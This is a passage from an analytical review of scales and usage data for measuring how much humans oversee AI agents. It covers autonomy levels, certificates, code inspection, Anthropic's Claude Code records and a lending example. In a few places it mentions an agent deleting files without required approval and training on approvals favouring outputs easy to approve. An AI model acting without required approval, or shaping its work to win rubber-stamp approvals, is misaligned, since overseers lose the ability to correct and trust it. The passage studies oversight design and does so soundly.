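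Workers' answers may also fall as AI improves, to the extent that they reflect how much a task needs human involvement. Some levels should stay high for other reasons. For example, a client may insist on talking to a person, or the law may require a person to make the decision.

### From wishes to actual use

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of attempts to measure which jobs AI could affect, argues for asking workers as well as experts. It warns that scores based on technical capability alone will overpredict job displacement where workers keep control over how they work. This is persuasive in the case of a self-employed editor who can refuse to use AI, but less so for an employee whose manager chooses the software. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes the related criticism that preference studies do not examine what happens after an employer deploys AI and workers have to operate within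 its rules.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to actual use. An AI classifier rated 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. It put 72% at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2. People doing the same type of task often worked at different levels. In conversations about making slide presentations, 58.7% were at H1 or H2, but users led many of the others. A single level per task, as in the 2025 survey, would not show this variation.

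Comparing the 72% with the survey's results cannot show whether people have the involvement they want, because the definitions changed. In 2025, H4 meant that the agent needed human input to succeed, but in 2026 it meant that the person led and the AI assisted. If someone closely directs an AI that could have done the task alone, the task is at H1 under the 2025 definition, but the person is at H4 under the 2026 one.

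The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. For each characteristic they studied, the researchers labeled ten public conversations and reworded the classifier's instructions until its labels completely matched their own. Because they tested the classifier on the same conversations they used to correct it, the perfect match does not show how well it labels new ones. Privacy protections prevented them from checking its labels against the Claude conversations.

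A person also has to start every chat, which makes high ratings for human involvement more likely. The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so it leaves out much of the work people delegate to the kind of AI the 2025 survey covered.

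## Levels for AI agents defined by the user's role

The Human Agency Scale rates tasks, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives developers five levels for deciding how often an agent should stop and involve its user. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, so the scale covers operating the agent but not building or auditing it.

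### One report at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels by changing only the user's role. The agent always has the same AI model and the same tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. It shares a computer with the user, who always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
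|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work and finds the sources and data. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Control everything, since the agent acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the two divide the work. It summarises reports while she forms hypotheses and analyses data | Edit the plan and the agent's text, and take over its work at any time |
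| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comment, request changes and pause the agent, but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It stops when it needs a password, and to confirm the report's format | Set in advance which actions need approval, supply passwords, and approve or reject |
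| L5 | Observer | The agent produces a finished report with code and figures | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

An L2 user who dislikes a paragraph can rewrite it, while an L3 user has to ask the agent for a new one. L3 and L4 differ in what the agent asks the user. At L3 it might ask what kind of report the user wants, whereas at L4 it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve it, offering alternatives if the user refuses.

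Under Baum and Laux's test, the L4 user is a gate for actions that need her approval and has no role in the others. The L5 user barely counts as a switch, because she can't block the agent's choice of a dataset without shutting the agent down.

The levels describe the kind of contribution the user makes, not the amount. An L4 user who wants to approve every website could spend an afternoon doing so, while an L3 user might answer only two questions.

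Feng and colleagues classified products as they stood in June 2025, putting Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their examples of L5 were research systems. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for agents in closed environments and for material so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

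### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, which is how well an agent performs. The running example shows why, because the same model works at all five levels. A highly capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job.

They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

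Without this distinction, an L5 rating could mean an unsupervised calculator or an unsupervised agent that makes payments. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore give agency five levels of its own:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools.
3. It can read outside sources.
4. It can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
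5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting an official filing.

The calculator agent would be at L5 for autonomy and L2 for agency. Safin and Balta argue that designers have to choose the two levels together, because an agent with high autonomy has fewer people to correct its mistakes. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any official record.

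### Certificates and the least involvement that works

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would then run private tests. If the developer later added a tool that could change a database, the agent would need a new certificate.

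Certificates could also help developers combine agents. In a system of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while L5 agents alone might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit the system.

To find an agent's level, they propose an *assisted evaluation*. The testers choose a pass mark, such as 80% of a set of tasks, and first let the agent work alone. If it passes, it is at L5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at L4. If it fails again, the user also gives advice, as at L3. The user's involvement keeps growing until the agent passes, and the least involvement it needed to pass determines its level.

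This procedure measures how much help an agent needs with the tested tasks, which is useful to an employer planning staff time. It doesn't measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, because it doesn't show how much control the design gives the user. Suppose an agent lets its user edit its work and take over at any time, which are L2 controls, but passes the test without help. The procedure puts it at L5, although the user still has those controls. If the testers raise the pass mark to 95%, the same agent may fall to L3, and a better model could move it back up.

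The evaluation also can't establish that an agent stays within its certificate. An L4 certificate implies that the agent asks before doing anything consequential. But an agent that deletes files without asking and then fails the task would not reach L5, because it did not succeed alone. To detect this, the certifying body would have to count actions taken without the required approval, whether or not the task succeeded.

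### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a user if it makes the initial request. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

This definition allows a chain of collaborators with no human in it. Suppose a bank's scheduling agent asks a research agent for a report on loan defaults every Monday. The two agents edit a plan together and divide the work, and the research agent does the same with a data agent. Both collaborations are at L2, where the user is a collaborator, but no person at the bank requested this week's report, edited the plan or checked the figures.

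The ratings are correct by Feng and colleagues' definitions, and they help a developer predict how each agent will behave towards the next. But they aren't evidence of human involvement. If the bank replaced a human approver with an AI approver, the agent that asks for approval would stay at L4. Safin and Balta say that handing a person's subtask to another agent can raise the system's autonomy, and warn that the resulting errors are harder to attribute. Their approach suits a regulator better. To show human involvement, a rating on Feng and colleagues' scale would also have to specify whether each user is a person.

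A different problem arises when one person runs many agents. Each level describes one agent's relationship with its user, so a person with 30 agents has 30 ratings. If all 30 agents are at L4 and each requests approval every ten minutes, she gets 180 requests an hour and has 20 seconds for each. With a single agent she would have ten minutes, but her role is "approver" in both cases. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at L4, but an agent is still rated L4 if its user approves requests without reading them.

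She could instead work with one lead agent that directs the other 29. If she edits the lead agent's plan and takes over its work but never sees what the others do, she is a collaborator only with the lead agent.

### Scoring the code instead

Another way to assess an agent is to read its code without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the orchestration code, which passes messages between AI models, tools and people, of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. Reading code is cheaper than testing an agent, and the agent can't do any harm because it isn't running.

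Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, two concerning its impact and three concerning oversight. The table gives the number of applications at low, middle and high autonomy. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among the researchers, extending the correction for chance to more than two raters.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Low / middle / high | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
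| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions between agents | No limit on interactions | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
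| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement between raters was fairly good (kappa = 0.64), though ten applications are a small sample. Raters could often look up the answer. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input that can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Actions were harder to score because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen.

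An application's code can also show where developers removed a protection. By default, AutoGen runs code in a container that keeps it from changing the machine directly. Most applications kept the framework's defaults, but one, Composio, consistently ran code outside the container.

The human-input setting alone does not show whether an agent needs a person's response to continue. Under "always", the agent asks for input after every step. If nobody answers, it waits, unless the developer has supplied an automatic reply, in which case it may continue after a delay.

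Systems with several agents are even harder to rate. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, GraphRAG and Dream Team, in which one sub-agent involves a person and the others work without one. Their scoring rule assigns a mixture of settings to the middle level, but they scored GraphRAG as low and Dream Team as high. They may have considered whether the person was the main source of input or only a fallback, but the rule doesn't include this distinction.

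Code also can't show whether a user understands what she approves, or how often the agent will ask in practice. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent. That is a fair objection to using code alone, but code is still better evidence of whether an agent can act without permission than a product description is.

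### Scales based on tasks and on the AI's role

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the six levels of driving automation into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). They rate efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical.

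| System | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 |

The separate efficacy rating distinguishes AlphaGo, which can affect only a game, from an AI model that can operate a computer. The autonomy ratings are less clear because they combine the share of tasks a system performs with the oversight it needs. AlphaGo is at A.3 partly because people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. During a game it consults nobody, so it could reasonably be at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that another AI system may provide an agent's external control, so a low autonomy rating on their scale doesn't guarantee human involvement either.

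Role names shared between scales can mislead, because some scales name the AI's role and others the user's. Lassiter and Bent (2026) place several scales side by side in *Defining AI Agents*, including a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role. On that scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. The order is reversed because a consultant contributes only when asked, so compared with collaboration, the AI has less autonomy when it is the consultant and more when the user is.

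### The five levels in risk tiers and public offices

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five levels to help sort agents into three risk tiers. L1 and L2 correspond to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. A rater also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data are and whether its actions can be undone. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

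The autonomy level therefore determines the tier by itself only at L5. In the illustrative ratings, a decision-support system at L1–L2 is in the top tier because it may handle regulated data, while a code-completion tool at L1 and a purchasing agent at L3 are both in the middle tier. Like Canada's impact levels, the tiers don't show how much people are involved.

A system of several agents gets the highest tier of any agent in it. The bank's chain of L2 collaborators would seem low-risk on the five levels. But one of the twelve dimensions separately covers human supervision, and a rater who noticed that nobody supervises the chain should give it a 3 on that dimension. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the criteria differently and reach different results.

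Safin and Balta adapted the levels for public offices and other regulated settings, and changed the top level, L5. Their L5 user monitors the system and can intervene, while the L5 user in Feng and colleagues' version has an off switch as their only control. A supervisor who can correct one case and let the software continue could therefore be an L5 user in Safin and Balta's version but not in Feng and colleagues'.

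One example is a public office whose software sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. If the software's confidence is high, it operates at L5 and sends the document by itself. If its confidence is low, it operates at L4 and an expert reviews the document first. Moving the confidence threshold changes how many documents people review, but the two levels stay the same.

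### Thirty products rated from public documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of the scale so far, covering 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025. Feng also helped devise the levels. The researchers relied on public material such as documentation, websites and demonstrations. They examined interfaces directly where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved.

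Most ratings came out as ranges:

| Product | Rating |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini | L1–L3 |
| ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user | L2–L4 |
| Perplexity's Comet browser | L4–L5 |
| HubSpot's Breeze, while a customer sets up a business agent | L1–L3 |
| HubSpot's Breeze, once the agent runs on automatic triggers | L5 |

The ranges are wide because one product can offer several ways of working. Staufer and colleagues put regular chat at L1 and "deep research" in the same product at L3–L5. They rate ChatGPT Agent at L2–L4, but describe its chat interface as L1–L4 when they include simple questions and answers. A customer learns little from a range of four levels out of five unless she knows which requests lead to which level, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate this.

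The two ratings for Breeze are more informative because they separate the person's role in setting up an agent from their role once it runs, which a single rating would merge. However, the L5 rating describes what customers can set up, not what they usually do. Breeze requires approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can work without it, and the index rates the most capable version that a customer can readily configure.

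Public documents also leave gaps at L5, the top level. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at this level, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a HubSpot Breeze agent. HubSpot may have built an off switch without documenting it, or may not have built one.

Translating between scales caused another difficulty. To enter the index, a product needed at least level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where the system does most tasks independently and relies on a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues equate A.3 with L2, where the user and agent share the work, but it seems closer to L3, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user. Equating A.3 with L3 could have excluded some products.

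The index doesn't show how well independent raters would agree on autonomy. Each expert covered certain kinds of information for all the products, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. Reviewers found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 entries, but the 1,350 included plain facts such as prices and release dates. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries and made substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

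Inspecting the code could settle some of the doubtful cases, but 23 of the 30 products are fully closed-source. Even with the code, finding out how many Breeze customers turn approval off would require usage records.

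## Measuring human involvement from usage records

Usage records can show what people do with an agent, but normally only the company that provides the agent has them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such records to estimate how much autonomy people give to agents that run on the company's AI model, Claude.

### Tool calls and coding sessions

Anthropic used two sources. One was its public interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. There it rated a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from thousands of customers. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file, running a program or sending a message. Anthropic had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests, so it could not follow a piece of work from start to finish.

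The other source was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for which Anthropic has the full sessions. A session consists of turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. These records show how people supervise an agent over time, but nearly all of them concern software engineering.

Sampling by tool call gives the most weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose nine agents each make ten calls with a person involved, while one coding agent makes 910 calls with no one involved. People are then involved with 90% of the agents but only 9% of the calls. Anthropic's percentages are shares of calls, and nearly half of those calls are for software engineering.

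### Claude as the rater

Privacy restrictions kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude rate them. Claude used each call's surrounding conversation and system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, to estimate how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. It also estimated the action's risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10.

Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to follow explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it operated independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the ten levels. It relied on Claude's general judgement, which could take in considerations that the researchers had not anticipated, and it accepts that the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with high average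 risk or autonomy:

| Action | Mean autonomy | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Without criteria for scoring, the meeting reminders could be rated low because the agent may be doing exactly what someone told it to do a month ago, or high because nobody takes part when a reminder goes out. The mean of 7.6 suggests that Claude gave more weight to the absence of a person, but no written rule required this, and another model might have decided differently. The averages are also weak because the scale is only ordinal.

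An AI rater can apply the same instructions to a million cases, far more than any panel of experts could. Such a large sample almost eliminates chance error. For a share of 73%, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27/998,481), or about 0.04 percentage points. However, if Claude tends to make the same mistake, a larger sample will contain that mistake in the same proportion. A second run by Claude would not establish whether its ratings are correct, since a high kappa between the two runs would show only that Claude is consistent with itself.

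### Human involvement that Claude imagined or could not see

Claude rated 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference: approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

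Anthropic's researchers checked some ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement. But it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, and Anthropic writes in another note that this happened "often". One cause is that a transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent. For example, if a bank's agent sorts emails from loan applicants, every call contains human writing, but the applicants aren't supervising the agent.

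Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. The study's main text doesn't give the error rate. If one in five of Claude's reports of human involvement were wrong, the 73% would fall to about 58%. Errors could also explain the difference between simple and complex tasks. That difference would vanish if 77% of the reports were right for simple tasks and all of them were right for complex ones, since 0.87 × 0.77 is about 0.67. False reports may well be more common for simple tasks, since sorting or moderating messages is often simple work.

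Anthropic also reports that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and in a footnote describes this figure as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. But the safeguards include restricted permissions, which a developer can set once and then leave alone. Setting permissions belongs to the design role and doesn't put anyone in a position to oversee a particular call, so the 73% figure is the more relevant upper bound.

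The records can also miss human involvement. If the bank's agent drafts refusal letters overnight and a loan officer corrects them in another program the next morning, her review does not appear in the records. Anthropic acknowledges this gap. The 73% figure is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement visible to Claude. If one in five of Claude's reports of human involvement were wrong, but people later reviewed another 20% of all the calls elsewhere, the true share would be about 78%.

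### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval, and they can interrupt Claude Code at any time. Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users | Apparent change in involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Less |
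| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | More |

Experienced users would seem less involved to a rater who counted approvals, but more involved to one who counted interruptions. Anthropic explains that people change how they oversee the agent. A new user who approves each action (a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms) has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user (a "switch") lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

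This explanation is plausible, but the two averages do not establish it. Suppose experienced users never interrupt auto-approved sessions, which contain 40% of their turns. Their overall interruption rate would still be 9% if they interrupted 15% of the turns in their other sessions. Some experienced users could then be supervising closely while others had stopped supervising. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

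The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. The auto-approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

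Not every interruption is an act of oversight. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Impatience can therefore raise the interruption rate as much as vigilance can.

The remaining 91% of experienced users' turns are even harder to interpret. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three oversight practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Interruptions record some of the steering. Users may audit the work in a different program, which these records would not show. A user who watches a whole turn and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who is away. Low override rates are ambiguous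 for the same reason.

People also take part when the agent asks them to. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation. A count of interruptions leaves out users' answers to these questions, although choosing an approach may influence the result more than stopping a slow program does. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

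The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A faster model would shorten turns without increasing human involvement, so turn length is a poor substitute for a record of what the user did.

### The case against mandatory approval

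Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that the focus should be on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agents that such a rule would slow down. It also holds the records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. It published the instructions it gave to Claude and disclosed that Claude's errors made human involvement look more common than it was, neither of which helps its case.

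Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts also supports the company's doubts about approval. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites this figure and calls the human in the loop a formality. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the figure could also mean that most requests were harmless. Users did not approve about one request in 14, and if some of those actions would have deleted important files, the prompts were worth having.

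The evidence for the alternative is weaker. The study shows that experienced users interrupt more, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes or prevent more harm than users who approve each step. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the intervention figures cover all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks. Better software could explain both changes without any improvement in oversight.

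Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even at the 99.9th percentile, turns lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long a person would work and the second how long the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, so users would have good reason to keep checking on an agent doing tasks of that length.

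Software is unusually well suited to supervision without step-by-step approval, because a developer can test code before releasing it. Anthropic notes that people may be slower to adopt this approach in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A regulator could accept Anthropic's argument about coding and still require a doctor's approval before an agent changes a dose.

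### Whether practice makes overseers worse

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have better instincts for when to step in. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use weakens the abilities oversight depends on.

Mitchell and colleagues argue first that the user is burdened by having to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. For instance, developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that formal accounts of the user's changing role, including the five user roles, omit the mental work each role demands.

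Over time, the user also gets less practice at the task. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at spotting a strategic omission.

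If a developer trains an agent using recorded approvals as evidence of success, a tired user's approvals count as much as a careful user's. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. The approval rate would rise as oversight got worse, and anyone using it to measure the agent's quality would see an apparent improvement.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from other settings, such as essay writing with chatbots and older forms of automation, or from developers' accounts of their own work. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how these abilities decline in different kinds of deployment. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is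 under way. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that users will fail to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues also would not require users to approve every action. They want designers to request approval only for decisions that need human judgement, and to let users review related actions together. Unlike Anthropic, they do not trust experience to produce good supervision, so they would have organisations make users do some of the work without AI, take breaks, and write down their own view before seeing the agent's.

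Anthropic could help settle this disagreement by planting the same harmless mistakes for users with ten sessions and users with 750, matched for programming skill. If the experienced group caught more, its higher interruption rate would be better evidence of active oversight. Following the same people for a year would show whether their ability to catch mistakes had declined.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose signs of weak review that a company could look for in ordinary records:

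- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- The user disagrees with the agent less often as the work gets more complex.
- The user doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

These signs are better evidence of attention than an approval rate is, but an employer could also use them to watch its staff. A reviewer who knows that the company times her can also wait before clicking.

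### Counts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other AI companies published figures in late 2026 on human involvement in their research and programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of certain research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers had delegated these tasks to agents, and each would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

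Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI has automated some parts of the work but people remain involved. In October, the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
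|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 73% | 46% | About 88% |
| Unit | Tool call by a customer's agent | Research task given to an agent | Code change |
| What counts | A person appears to be involved | The agent completes the task without help | A person steers or contributes |
| A higher figure suggests | More human involvement | Less human involvement | More human involvement |

A single laboratory could report both Google DeepMind's 88% and OpenAI's 46%, because the first is the share of code changes that involved people and the second is the share of tasks that agents completed without help. Subtracting 88% from 100% therefore doesn't give a figure comparable to OpenAI's. Suppose a laboratory gives agents 100 tasks. They complete 46 without help, and each of these leads to one code change. The other 54 need help and lead to three changes each, or 162 in total. Employees make another 175 changes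 outside these tasks. People have then steered or contributed to 337 of the 383 code changes, or 88%, even though agents completed 46% of the tasks unaided.

The result also depends on what "steer" means. Nearly every change would qualify if it included giving the agent its task, but far fewer would if it covered only corrections made during the work. OpenAI's figure covers tasks that a researcher has already chosen to delegate, so choosing them does not count as help. The remaining 54% can include both tasks the agent failed and tasks it completed with a person's help, a difference that matters when measuring how much people did.

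OpenAI's share also depends on what researchers delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If a laboratory delegated only these two kinds of task, the same agents would have an overall success rate of 38.5% with one check for every three coding tasks, and 65.5% with three checks for every coding task.

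According to Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that included assisted tasks would not show those interventions.

None of these figures measures how important the human contribution was. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. This is compatible with humans being involved in 88% of code changes, because a person may contribute one sentence of guidance to a change that AI writes, or the idea that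 makes the change worthwhile.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this kind of work, including how researchers divide their time. Hours would be easier to compare between companies than tasks or code changes, which each company can define in its own way. OpenAI's November report already has a section on where its researchers spend their time. Total hours would not be enough, though, because an hour of clicking "approve" would count the same as an hour of deciding which experiment to run.

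## Comparing and combining ratings across roles and systems

The figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ partly because each company counted something different. Ratings of a single system can also differ when raters use scales that measure different things.

### One lender on nine scales

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week. Its software classifies 750 as weak, rejects 600 of those by itself, and records each rejection in a log that loan officers can open. It sends the other 400 applications to the officers, each with a recommendation, and an officer decides each case and enters the decision.

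Annotators spent two weeks labelling old loans for this system. Designers trained the model, set its rules, and now retrain it every quarter on the officers' decisions. Thirty rejected applicants appeal each week, and an appeals team reverses ten of those rejections. The designers have changed one rule at the team's suggestion. An auditor checks a sample of decisions once a year.

The table gives one reasonable rating on each scale. An empty cell means the scale has no level for that role. The driving and clinical scales do not cover lending, so their ratings are analogies. The Canadian row treats the lender as a federal department whose questionnaire result was Level II. The survey answers behind the Human Agency ratings are invented.

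| Scale | Design role | Operation role | Oversight role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | | Rejections 8, referrals 4 | |
| Driving automation levels | | Level 4 | |
| IGP scale | Annotators IGP111, designers IGP232 | Loan officers IGP212 | Appeals team IGP222, auditor IGP211 |
| CSET's Framework C | | Action | |
| Canada's impact levels | | Level II: no person required | Level II: quality assurance and power to override (2024 draft) |
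| Liu and Liu's clinical levels | | Rejections A3, referrals A1 | |
| Human Agency Scale | | H4 (officers), H2 (AI experts) | |
| Feng and colleagues' agent levels | | L4 | |
| Anthropic's usage measure | | A person takes part in 40% of decisions | |

### Why the ratings differ

Some of the ratings differ because the scales rate different units. The ten-level scale and the clinical scale have two entries each because the rater treated rejections and referrals as separate actions. The L4 rating covers the whole product, since an L4 agent acts alone except in cases its user has reserved for approval. A rater who looked only at the rejections would choose L5. Framework C also gives a system one level, but it has no level for a mixture, so a rater thinking of the referrals could choose "decision" instead of "action". The Human Agency Scale rates a task, in this case judging a loan's risk, so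 its H4 rating applies equally to the 600 applications that no officer decides.

Other differences depend on whose involvement counts. Only the IGP scale has entries in the design column. It gives the loan officers a low level for Guidance, although they decide 400 cases a week, because they contribute only data to making the software. It gives the appeals team a higher level because the designers adopted the team's suggestion. The team's power to reverse a rejection matters far more to applicants but doesn't affect the rating. Anthropic's measure would include the appeals only if they appeared in the same records as the original decisions, and the share would then rise to 43%.

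The remaining differences are between intended and observed use. The driving level depends on what the designers meant the software to do, and the Canadian entries depend on what the rules require. The Human Agency ratings record opinions about how much human involvement the task needs. Only the 40% measures what happened. If a fault made the software refer 900 of the 1,000 applications for a month, the 40% would rise to 90%, but the driving level would stay at 4 and the impact level at II.

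If the overworked officers then accepted every recommendation unread, even the 90% would stay the same.

### Why levels should not be averaged

A manager who sees nine rows may ask for one number. Suppose the lender and a rival each rate three tasks on a five-level scale, where 5 means the software acts alone.

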